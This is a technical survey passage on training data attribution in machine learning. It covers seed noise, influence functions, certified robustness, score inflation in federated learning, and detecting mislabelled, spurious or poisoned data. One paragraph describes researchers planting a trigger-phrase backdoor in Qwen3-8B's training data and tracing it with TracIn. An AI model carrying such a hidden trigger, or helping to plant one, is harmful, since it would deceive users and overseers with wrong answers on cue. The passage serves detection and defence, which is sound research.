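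Seed noise also lowers the linear datamodeling score of a good attribution method. By Vary and colleagues' formula, with a ratio of 3.43, a method that perfectly predicted the average outcome would correlate with the results at only about 0.48 if researchers retrained once per subset, and 0.77 if they averaged five retrainings. Some of the poor agreement between attribution scores and retraining results must therefore come from seed noise in the retraining.

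Training with the same seeds with and without an example cancels part of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) uses this approach to test attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model, with 1,024 training passages. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the passages and 50 more that each lacked one randomly chosen passage, for a total of 2,550 training runs. They removed each passage from its batch without moving the others, because moving them would have changed every later batch and acted like a new seed. After they averaged over seeds, the scores from two attribution methods had Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects. The scores therefore contain some information about single examples, but not enough to rank them reliably.

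### Trained networks as random draws

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat a trained network as a random draw from the networks that the same data could have produced. A leave-one-out effect is then the difference between two draws, one from networks trained with the example and one from networks trained without it. This difference has a variance as well as an average, and they argue that the average alone is not enough to judge its reliability.

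To estimate both, they trained ten networks with each example and ten without it, and saved each network after each of its last five passes through the data, giving 50 networks with the example and 50 without. In some experiments, the ten runs had different starting weights. In others, they had the same starting weights and differed only in how the examples were grouped into batches. They then used a statistical test to compute a p-value for each pair of training and test images, and treated an effect as distinguishable from noise if its p-value was below 0.05.

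They kept the datasets small so that they could test every possible pair. One had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They used small convolutional networks and a larger image network called a vision transformer, in which they trained only a small set of added weights. The table gives average p-values for the effects they measured by retraining.

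| Network | Images | What differed between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | Three digits | Batches | 0.025 |
| Two convolutional layers | Three digits | Starting weights | 0.33 |
| Two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.69 |
| Two convolutional layers | All of MNIST (1,000 pairs) | Starting weights | 0.76 |
| Vision transformer | Three digits | Batches | 0.79 |
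| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.78 |

In the first row, almost every training digit had a consistent effect on almost every test digit. Changing the starting weights removed most of that consistency. Stable pairs were usually a minority, though every experiment with a convolutional network produced some, while the vision transformer produced almost none.

The p-values are more useful for comparing rows than for reading literally. A well-calibrated test averages 0.5 when no example has any effect, and four of these averages are far above that. The test compares all 50 networks trained with an example to all 50 trained without it, without accounting for their shared seeds, which exaggerates the noise. It also treats the 2,500 differences as independent, which understates the noise. The CIFAR-10 networks are another weakness. The two-layer ones, trained on 500 photographs, classified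 only about 38% of test images correctly, so nobody would need to explain their predictions in practice.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that a stable score can be misleading. One method scores examples by the angle between their gradients. On the three digits, its average p-value was 0.003, while retraining with the same variation in starting weights gave 0.33, so the method consistently indicated effects that retraining could not reproduce. For influence functions, however, the pairs whose scores varied most between seeds tended also to have the most variable true effects. An analyst with a few retrained networks could therefore treat disagreement between their influence scores as a warning that the true effect may vary too.

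They advise trusting a score only when the example's effect is large compared with the variation between training runs, and not using attribution at all where no such pairs exist. This is sensible, but following it takes a lot of compute. Confirming that a pair is stable requires retraining the model many times, which estimating the effect was meant to avoid.

### Explaining what training tends to produce

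One response is to explain the whole range of possible networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ask how removing an example changes the distribution of outputs over training runs. They measure the change in the average, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the distribution with the example would have to move to become the distribution without it.

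These measures can pick out different examples. Suppose every classifier trained with a certain photograph gives the husky a "wolf" probability of 0.6. Without that photograph, half the seeds give 0.3 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.6 in both cases, so the average leave-one-out effect is zero. Yet removing the photograph makes half the classifiers answer "husky", when none did before. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they fitted a curve to a few points. Removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more.

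They also defend influence functions against the poor results on single examples, under the heading "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They prove that if training runs long enough with shrinking steps and settles in a local minimum, differentiating through the run gives nearly the same answer as the influence function formula, except possibly in directions where the loss is flat. The proof does not require a convex loss, but like the original derivation it requires training to converge. An analyst can then train several networks, shift each one by the amount the formula predicts, and treat the results as a sample of the networks that training without the example would produce.

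The experiments only partly support this defence. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between average influence scores and average retraining effects, but 50 networks each way may be far too few to measure those effects. The GPT-2 experiment reduced the noise by pairing seeds and showed a modest correlation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common methods closely approximate the distribution after one example is removed, but a single removal hardly changes the distribution, so a prediction of no change would also come close. Their test of removing a larger group is more convincing, because for a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the predicted distributions were closer to the retrained ones than the original distribution was.

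Attribution of this kind explains the training procedure. It can show that a lender's data and training method tend to produce classifiers that refuse a certain applicant, and which records strengthen that tendency. It doesn't explain why the classifier the lender actually used refused her.

### Explaining the classifier that was trained

Another response is to fix the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do with MAGIC, so that only changes to the data can change the output, but the resulting explanation may not apply to the next classifier trained. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested this on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, MAGIC's calculation overflowed, and when they limited its size, the scores predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. Over stretches of 100 steps, however, the scores in their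 larger model predicted the effect of removing text well, with median correlations of at least 0.86. They then scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (update rules). The rankings from different runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, so knowing which blocks mattered most in one run barely helped predict which mattered in another.

Patterns across kinds of text did recur. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training data. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples partway through training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly for the format.

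*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for grouping in models that learn from synthetic tables. Stability across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence scores of single training tasks and 0.91 when the researchers grouped tasks by how they had been generated. Since even the single scores were fairly stable, the near-zero correlations in the arithmetic models do not hold for all models. For the husky, the explanation "the wolves all stood in snow" is more likely to hold under a new seed than "photograph 17 caused this", because snow matches the label perfectly in the training data whatever the seed.

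Bayesian influence functions also start from one trained network, despite a name that suggests a range of them. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, let the weights wander at random around their trained values, with training pulling them towards low loss and a penalty pulling them back to where they started. They record the losses on the training example and the test example along the way. The influence is minus the covariance of the two:

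influence of z on z′ = −Cov(ℓ(z, w), ℓ(z′, w))

If the two losses rise and fall together among nearby networks, giving the training example more weight should reduce both. The method doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and Kreer and colleagues report that it predicts the results of retraining as well as the best methods that invert one.

This method and the influence function give the same predictions for the classifier with one threshold and the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10. Without the penalty, the wandering threshold has an average of 4 and a variance of 1/4. Its covariance with the loss on the 10 is −6 × 1/4 = −1.5, so the predicted threshold without the 10 is 2.5. A penalty equivalent to damping of 1 halves the variance and changes the prediction to 3.25. The meaning of the score therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which Kreer and colleagues acknowledge they have no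 rigorous way to choose. Like the PBRF, the method explains how the finished classifier still depends on an example, not what another seed or a full retraining would have produced.

### What someone refused a loan needs to know

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could contest a decision if the training data behind it were noisy or of low quality. Suppose a lender's training set contains a default recorded by mistake. With that record, 55 of every 100 seeds produce a classifier that refuses a certain applicant, compared with 52 without it. With the seed the lender happened to use, removing the record turns the refusal into an approval.

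The mistaken record is correctly described as decisive in an explanation of this classifier and as a minor influence in an explanation of the training procedure. The applicant needs the explanation of the classifier to argue that she was refused the loan because of the mistake, since this classifier made the decision. The lender cannot defend itself by pointing out that most of the other classifiers, which it never used, would have refused her anyway.

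But she also has a second, possibly stronger complaint. Even with the mistake in the data, the model would have approved her with 45 of 100 seeds, so the outcome depended heavily on a random number. No training record explains this dependence, and an explanation of the single run would not reveal it. She needs to know how her result varies between seeds as well as what caused it in this case.

The lender needs the explanation of the procedure when it decides what to fix, because its next classifier will probably have a different seed. Correcting the one record would then reduce the chance of refusing such an applicant by only three percentage points. The explanation of the single run also depends on the lender having saved the starting weights and the order of the examples. Without these, it cannot repeat the run with the mistaken record removed, whatever attribution method it uses.

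### Contributors who inflate their scores

Seeds distort scores, and people may also have reasons to distort them on purpose. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital in a group trains the model on its own patients' data and sends only the weight changes to a central server. The server can score each hospital's contribution, and the group might use the scores to divide payments or decide who stays.

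Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one dishonest participant could substantially raise its own score while the shared model stayed as accurate as before. Most of the honest participants' shares fell. The dishonest participant needed no access to others' data and no control over the server, and its contributions passed checks for unusual changes to the weights. The result held for several datasets, models and scoring methods.

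Checking the model's accuracy therefore does not reveal whether participants earned their scores honestly. A score may correctly measure how much a participant's submissions improved the model and still be a misleading measure of the data that participant holds. Gao and colleagues studied scores for whole participants' contributions to overall performance, so their finding threatens payments more directly than it threatens an explanation of how one husky was classified. It would also matter for explanations if an auditor used such scores to decide whose data had shaped a model.

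### What a robustness guarantee covers

A mathematical guarantee could bound how far changes in the data can move a score. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) calculate an interval around each score that is meant to contain its value for every training distribution within a chosen distance of the real one. If the intervals for two scores don't overlap, no change within that distance can reverse their order, and their ranking counts as certified.

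For models with a strictly convex loss, Li, Li and Chen prove that a wide enough interval contains the true leave-one-out effect, provided the change in the data is small. Such a proof isn't possible for whole neural networks, because a slight change in the data can lead training to a different minimum. They avoid this problem by using TRAK scores with fixed features. In their main experiment, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet, froze everything except its last layer, and trained that layer's 5,130 weights on CIFAR-10.

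With ordinary distance between features, none of the rankings could be certified. TRAK scores give great weight to directions in which the training examples hardly vary, so a tiny movement in one of them could change a score enormously. Measuring distance relative to how much the training examples vary in each direction makes movements in these directions count as large. This change reduced the bound on sensitivity by a factor of 76, and 68.7% of the rankings were certified.

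The scores were the same for both the 0% and 68.7% figures. The second figure is higher because the most damaging changes count as large under the new distance, so the guarantee excludes many of them. The new distance may be a reasonable description of ordinary variation in data, but a dishonest contributor has no reason to keep their examples within the chosen distance.

The guarantee is weakest for test inputs unlike anything in the training set. The theorem gives these inputs very wide intervals, which Li, Li and Chen consider appropriate. But their algorithm caps one of the quantities that determine the width, so it can make the intervals narrower than the theorem requires. They describe the cap as conservative, although the proof no longer supports the intervals it affects.

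The guarantee also does not cover a new seed, because it assumes one set of features, and retraining the network from different starting weights would produce others. A certified ranking could also be stable but based on the wrong scores, since the certificate limits how far a TRAK score can move without testing whether the score matches what retraining would show.

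## Finding faults in the data that the weights do not show

Attribution scores that are too noisy to rank ordinary examples can still expose a fault if the fault has a large effect. Koh and Liang showed this in an experiment on hospital records, which also tested whether reading a classifier's weights is enough. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals to predict readmission within 30 days. Each patient had 127 features, such as age group, length of stay and test results.

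The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. A classifier trained on the altered data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

Koh and Liang first looked for the fault in the weights. The classifier has one weight for a feature that is 1 for children and 0 for everyone else. If it had learned something odd about children, this weight might have stood out, but 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. They then picked a misclassified child at random and calculated every training patient's influence on that prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. The three who had returned pushed the classifier towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. Using the formula for altered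 examples, Koh and Liang also found that the child feature accounted for much of the four children's influence.

### Would a better network explanation have found it?

The comparison was uneven because the coefficients describe the whole classifier, while the influence scores explained one prediction about one child. Koh and Liang did not try using the coefficients to explain that same prediction, which would mean multiplying each one by the child's own value for that feature. Any of the 14 features with a value of 0 would then have contributed nothing, and the child feature might have come near the top.

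Even so, the coefficient would not have shown how little evidence supported it. Take a simpler classifier that knows only whether a patient is a child, and suppose that half the adults return. The coefficient is log 3, or about 1.1, whether three of four children return or 3,000 of 4,000. An analyst who sees only the coefficient can't tell a pattern found in thousands of patients from a chance result in four. The standard error would distinguish the two cases, at about 1.15 for the four children and 0.04 for the 4,000, but calculating it requires information about the training data. With all 24 children included, the coefficient would have been about −1.9, so being a child would have lowered the predicted risk.

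This is good evidence that the data can matter to someone deciding whether to trust a classifier. It is weaker evidence for influence functions, because a table of patients by age group would also have shown the four children. To make that table, the analyst would have had to think of age. Influence functions don't require that, but they do require a suitable mistake to start from. Koh and Liang started from a misclassified child, and a misclassified adult would probably have led them to different training examples.

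Influence functions also could not score the 20 missing children, because they can score only patients in the training set. The analyst sees four very influential children and has to work out that there should have been more.

### One fish, two classifiers

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish, an Inception network and a pixel-based support vector machine. Both classified a test photograph of a fish correctly, so their accuracy on it could not reveal any difference in how they did so. From the two training photographs that most helped each classifier, Koh and Liang concluded that the network had picked up the distinctive look of a clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched pictures superficially.

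We could have predicted part of this from the architecture, because the support vector machine's formula for comparing two photographs gives a value close to zero when their pixels differ a lot, so distant photographs were bound to have little influence. The Inception result is more surprising but less complete, because Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer. As with the husky classifier, the scores don't explain where the features underneath came from. The dog and fish photographs came from ImageNet, which was probably also the source of Inception's original training data. If so, some of them may have affected the classifier in both the original training and the retraining, and the scores cover only the retraining.

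The same network also provides a case where looking at the data would not help. Koh and Liang altered training photographs too slightly for a person to notice, choosing each alteration to make the classifier fail on a particular test photograph. The classifier originally got 591 of 600 test photographs right. For 335 of those 591, altering one of the 1,800 training photographs was enough to change the answer, and altering ten was enough for all but one of the 591. In the network's last layer of features, however, an altered photograph moved about as far as a typical photograph lies from the centre of its class. Someone defending against such an attack might therefore do better to examine the network than the photographs, though Koh and Liang did not test this.

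### Wrong labels

Finding mislabelled examples is the most common practical test of data attribution. Koh and Liang flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then trained a logistic regression to detect spam from the words in each email. They simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any flipped labels. They ordered the emails by self-influence, which estimates how much higher the classifier's loss on an email would be if it had not trained on that email. Over 40 repeats, this worked better than checking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest loss.

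Loss is the baseline that matters, because it takes one pass through the data and no Hessian. For logistic regression, the size of an email's self-influence is

(1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label and x is the list of word features. The factor (1 − p)² ranks emails exactly as the loss does. The other factor measures how unusual the email's words are, and so how easily it can bend the classifier to fit it.

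Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong label of an email full of rare words, because it has fitted that email closely, and 0.5 to the correct label of an ambiguous email. The losses are 0.22 and 0.69, so a person going by loss would check the ambiguous email first. If the rare words raise xᵀH⁻¹x to 10 for the mislabelled email, compared with 1 for the ambiguous one, the self-influences are 0.4 and 0.25, and the mislabelled email comes first. In the classifier with one threshold and four training values, the curvature is the same for every example, so self-influence is always twice the loss and the Hessian does not change the ranking.

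*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls self-influence better grounded in theory than the size of the loss. The theory applies best to models like the spam classifier and less well to deep networks, where the formula's assumptions fail.

How well self-influence finds mislabelled examples also depends on whether the mistakes are systematic. Mucsányi and colleagues assume they are not, and explain that a mislabelled example tends to be one of a kind, so no other example helps to reduce its loss. If a hospital gave the wrong label to every X-ray from one machine, each of those X-rays would have many others like it, and its self-influence would be low. Its loss would also be low once the classifier had learned the machine's pattern.

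Researchers mostly test methods for finding data faults on mistakes they add themselves. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) both mislabel 10% of their training data. The 2024 study uses the task mainly to check its scores where leave-one-out retraining would take too long, and stresses that its method has other purposes. The 2025 study rescales its scores using the setting that worked best for finding the wrong labels, which differed between two networks. Someone cleaning a real dataset could not choose the setting that way, because they would not know which labels were wrong.

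### Noisy photographs

Li and colleagues ran a larger test on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with between 5% and 40% of the labels wrong. They set aside another 5,000 photographs with verified labels and looked for training photographs that harmed the network's predictions on those 5,000. As in their work on the three choices behind a score, they varied the behaviour that each method measured. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels among the top 10% of photographs that each method flagged, when 20% of all labels were wrong.

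| Method | Measuring the loss | Measuring the correct class's score | Measuring that score minus the highest other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence functions | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Random selection got 20%, and a plain comparison of the network's activations got 22%. The choice of behaviour to explain mattered as much as the choice of method. TracIn was far better with the class score than with the loss, while influence functions were worse with it. The default, the loss, did not give the best result for either method.

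Li and colleagues also removed the flagged photographs and retrained. Removing TracIn's top 10%, chosen by the class score, raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7. Much of the change may have come from retraining itself, because removing a random 1% lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8. Removing only the top 1% lowered accuracy for every method, even when more than 99% of those photographs had wrong labels.

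On another network, VGG-19, the plain comparison of activations beat two of the three attribution methods. Random selection scored 0.20, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The plain comparison scored 0.37, while gradient similarity and influence functions each scored 0.31 at best. TracIn still did much better, at 0.80.

Li and colleagues did not include training loss as a baseline. Their results show that attribution can find wrong labels much better than guessing, but not that it beats training loss, which takes little compute and which Koh and Liang tested on spam. Li and colleagues also did not test the obvious alternative for anyone with 5,000 verified labels, which is to train a classifier on those alone and check where its predictions differ from the remaining labels.

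### Sentences that share words

A spurious correlation is harder to find than a wrong label because each example can be correct. In natural language inference, a classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training sets, pairs that share many words are more likely to be labeled "follows". A classifier can score well by counting shared words and then wrongly decide that "the lawyer paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the lawyer".

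Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, argued that highlighting single words can't reveal this kind of fault, since the overlap is a relation between two sentences. They trained BERT, a language model, on 10,000 pairs. They then calculated how much the training examples influenced its answers to 30 pairs from HANS, a test set in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For the pair they examined most closely, the most influential training examples were about unrelated subjects, but all had overlapping words.

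The scores partly predicted the effect of removing data and retraining. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs that most supported an answer, the retrained model's confidence in it fell by 11.6% on average. Removing a random 10% raised it by 0.1%. They also measured whether overlap was greater among the most influential training pairs, both supporting and opposing, than among those with little influence. This tendency was about five times as strong for the HANS pairs as for ordinary ones.

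This does not show that the overlap caused the answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. Influential examples often resemble the test example, and every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the influential pairs might overlap only because they resemble the test pair. The measure was also almost identical whether the model answered "follows" or "does not follow". Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detected the overlap in both cases, but it does not show how much the overlap affected either answer.

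Influence functions did not discover the problem either. The HANS paper had already raised the suspicion because several models answered "follows" far too often on its test pairs. That check requires only well-chosen inputs, not the weights or the training data.

Training a classifier on only part of each input can expose a related fault. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small network on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, and it reached 89.4% accuracy. The same network trained without the premises still reached 61.6%, while always choosing one of the three labels would get 33.3%. The hypotheses must therefore contain clues to their own labels. This check took one extra training run and no attribution, but it doesn't identify the clues and can't detect overlap between premise and hypothesis.

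It also doesn't prove that the network trained on both sentences uses the clues. A model may use only some of the correlations in its training data, so *UNMASK* (2026) first searches a text classifier's training data for attributes correlated with a label, then tests which of them the trained model relies on.

Influence scores can help repair a model as well as diagnose its faults. In *FASTIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) cut the time to find the most influential examples for one prediction from over two hours to about a minute and a half. They then found the ordinary training examples that most helped with a small sample of HANS pairs, and trained the model further on those examples. Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8 percentage points, about 2.5 more than when they trained directly on the sampled pairs. But on the part of HANS built around simple word overlap, the loss improved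 and the accuracy did not.

### When highlighting words works better

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) compared explanation methods on film reviews in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Some reviews include a numerical rating, and their classifier used it instead of the rest of the text. Replacing each rating with its opposite, such as 9 with 1, changed 34% of the predictions. They then checked whether each method's five highest-ranked words included a number from 1 to 10. Those from Integrated Gradients, a network explanation, did for 78% of reviews, while those from influence scores alone never did.

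The comparison put influence scores at a disadvantage because they rank whole reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave every word in an influential review the same importance, so common words could easily outrank the ratings. Still, an analyst reading the reviews would face much the same problem. A simple statistic of how often words occur with each label, which needs no classifier, did better than influence scores. Numbers made up 20% of its top five words overall. The statistic is not strictly comparable, however, because it had no access to the test reviews.

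Network explanations also did better on tweets labelled for offensive language. They highlighted punctuation and the @ sign, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues could find no pattern in the influential tweets. Influence scores were useful for finding a fault related to sentence structure. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the training examples that most influenced the answer to "Is X the same as Y?" tended to have the same form. To check whether the classifier depended on this form, they changed the questions to "Is X different from Y?". Every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did.

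These results support Han and colleagues' view that influential examples are most useful when a fault can't be traced to a single word. But in each case the researchers confirmed the fault by changing the input and watching the output, which requires only the trained classifier.

### A cue that is missing from the picture

Network explanations work least well when a classifier fails because something is missing from its input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified a sheep without one as a cow. In these misclassified photographs, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. Comparing gradients, a form of data attribution, identified photographs of sheep with red squares as the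 most influential training examples.

Here the data explanation exposed a fault that the network explanation missed, but it was compared with weak alternatives. If every training sheep had the square, an analyst could have found the fault by opening a few photographs of sheep at random. Grad-CAM might also have highlighted the square if Bacha and George had applied it to one of those photographs. A plain gradient map could in principle have highlighted the empty corner, where a change would have affected the score. Bacha and George also tried influence functions as an alternative, with less satisfactory results.

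Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the analyst doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the pictures in one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class. They then tested network explanations and influence functions on pictures with and without the signal.

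When the test picture was a tagged X-ray, the faulty classifier's most influential training examples included more tagged X-rays than a normal classifier's did. When the test picture had no tag, the influential examples did not distinguish the two classifiers. Concept probes likewise detected tags and stripes only when the analyst probed for them. Heat maps could highlight a visible tag in a tagged picture, but they also did so for normal classifiers that did not use the tag. No method was reliable for blur.

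The test for influence functions was crude because it compared only how many of the top-ranked training examples belonged to the correct class. It could not detect a tag in the X-rays that a person would notice, but participants who had not been warned did not reliably reject the faulty classifiers either.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence on prior knowledge in a language model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained to answer multiple-choice science questions. They poisoned 500 of its 5,000 training examples so that a certain phrase, in a certain context, would produce a wrong answer. Without the phrase, the model was right about 94% of the time, so ordinary testing would not reveal the fault. When they ran TracIn on prompts containing the phrase, 84% of the 500 examples it ranked highest were poisoned. Removing the 500 top-ranked examples and retraining cut the attack's success rate from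 81% to 5%, about as low as removing all the poisoned examples did. With prompts that lacked the phrase, TracIn's ranking score fell from 0.87 to 0.31 at best, where 1 is perfect.

Attribution was therefore very good at finding the cause of a fault that the researchers could already trigger. On a Llama model with a weaker version of the fault, however, the best attribution method scored 0.46, while a simpler method, measuring similarity between activations, scored 0.63, though its result varied widely between seeds.

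*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) traces spurious correlations to stages of training instead of to individual examples. It divides a training run into ten stages and scores each stage's effect on performance. In separate three-stage runs, it checks the scores by skipping a stage and retraining. Its tests on face photographs and online comments also used datasets whose misleading cues researchers had already documented.

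### A cheaper way to find the exceptions

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for training examples that go against a spurious correlation, such as the few water birds that stand on land in Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs. The search doesn't require a known fault or a failed prediction to start from. Training loss doesn't identify these examples once training has converged, because the network has by then fitted them too, so Kumar perturbs each training photograph in a fixed way and checks whether the prediction changes.

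The exceptions change far more often. According to Kumar, this is because the network classifies most photographs by a shared rule, such as the background, but fits each exception through details specific to that photograph, which are easier to disrupt. The check takes two passes through the network for each training photograph and needs no Hessian or background labels. Giving the exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

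The method needs the training photographs, but it finds the exceptions from the network's behaviour and doesn't estimate what any photograph contributed to the weights. It also works only if the training set contains exceptions, and the husky classifier's training set had none.

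## Whether influential examples are relevant and help people understand

A training example can have a large, correctly measured effect on a prediction and still do little to help a reader understand it. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a network to identify which language a surname comes from, and it correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. Influence functions identified names such as Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai and Jugai as influential. These names are also Russian, but the network had misclassified all of them as Japanese. A reader would struggle to see from them why the network classified Vasyukov as Russian.

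### Why misfits rank so high

Names like these rank high because the network gets them wrong. In logistic regression, the size of an example's gradient is the size of its features multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of its recorded label. Suppose two training examples have equally large features. If we leave out the Hessian for simplicity, the influence of each is proportional to 1 − p times the cosine between its gradient and the test example's (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). One is a misfit with p = 0.05 and a cosine of only 0.1. The other is a typical example with p = 0.95 and a cosine of 0.9. Their influences are proportional to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the misfit is about twice as influential. The size of its gradient doesn't depend on the test example, so it will tend to rank high for many others as well.

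Barshan and colleagues found that influence functions often select the same training example for different test examples. For each of 10,000 MNIST test digits, they used influence functions to find the training digit that most helped a logistic regression classify it. They got only 2,704 different training digits, and the classifier gave the labels of those digits an average probability of 0.17.

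Their remedy is to find the example that could change the test loss most if the weights may move only a fixed distance δ. Giving an example extra weight ε moves the weights by about ε‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, ŵ)‖, so the largest permitted ε is δ divided by the length ‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, ŵ)‖. Multiplying this by the influence, and dropping δ because it is the same for every example, gives

relative influence of z on z′ = (influence of z on z′) / ‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, ŵ)‖

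The division removes the effect of how strongly each example changes the weights, so the score depends only on the direction of the change. In the invented case, the misfit now scores 0.1 and the typical example 0.9. A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its weights, and divides by the square root of the example's self-influence.

Relative influence selected 8,582 different training digits for the 10,000 test digits, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.93. For the name Vasyukov, the selected examples became Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov and others with the same ending. The selected digits also affected the model's predictions. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training digit and retrained the model. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 when the training digit was selected by influence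 functions and 0.0084 when it was selected by relative influence, a difference within the margin of error. Removing the most similar training digit raised the loss by 0.0048. The digits selected by relative influence moved the weights only about a tenth as far as those selected by influence functions.

However, relative influence discards information. The classifier with one threshold and the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 has a single weight, which can move only up or down, so all four values get the same relative influence apart from its sign. The 10 scores no higher than the training value 3, even though removing the 10 changes the classification of a 3 and removing the training value 3 changes nothing. Few classifiers are this simple, but relative influence is the wrong score for predicting what a deletion would do.

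Barshan and colleagues also object to misfits because they do "not inspire confidence in the model". That is a doubtful reason for leaving misfits out, because if the surname network succeeds partly because of odd names it still gets wrong, a tidy list of names ending in "kov" makes the network look more dependable than it is. Barshan and colleagues accept that a developer cleaning a dataset may want to see both lists, and they leave the question of which list helps people more to a future user study.

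### What a viewer reads into an example

The names ending in "kov" share an obvious feature, but photographs usually share several. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that if two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model uses the shape.

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) analyses such misreadings using research on how people explain one another's actions. According to the paper, people want to know which facts about the world led to a decision, how the decision-maker represented those facts, and what would have happened otherwise. When an explanation leaves one of these out, people fill the gap themselves, often by imagining what they would have thought in the decision-maker's place. On this view, an explanation succeeds if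 the model's later behaviour doesn't contradict what the person understood from the explanation.

Influential examples identify a cause of a prediction but don't show how the model represents it. In Jacovi and colleagues' illustration, a classifier labels a cat as a carnivore, and the most influential training picture shows a tiger. A viewer might conclude that the classifier recognises the cat family, or that it treats striped fur as the mark of a carnivore. The two guesses lead to different predictions for a lion. If the classifier labels a lion as a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same tiger, the viewer may take the tiger as a contrast and look for what it has that the lion lacks.

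The sign of an influence score indicates whether the tiger supported or opposed the answer, and showing it would remove some of this confusion. People would still have to guess whether the stripes mattered. Bacha and George reduce this guesswork by marking the relevant part of the training example.

Explanations of the network leave gaps too. If a method highlights "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", the reader can't tell whether the classifier treats the word as a nationality or as a type of food. A concept probe can detect that a network represents whiskers in a picture of a cat, but the network may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting people test their guesses on further inputs. With the cat, they could edit out the stripes and run the classifier again. This test doesn't require the training data.

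Jacovi and colleagues' analysis predicts misreadings but involved no participants, so it can't show how common those misreadings are. Their definition of success is also generous, since someone who sees the husky classifier label only wolves in snow and huskies on grass could meet it while still believing that the classifier looks at the animals. They accept that a person's understanding of a model is only as good as the search for contradictions.

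### Retraining without the relevant sentences

Researchers can test whether top-ranked examples are relevant without asking anyone to interpret them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with small GPT-2-type language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the full training set and another without the sentences that had that property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these items, they knew that the removed sentences had made the difference, and they could count how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed.

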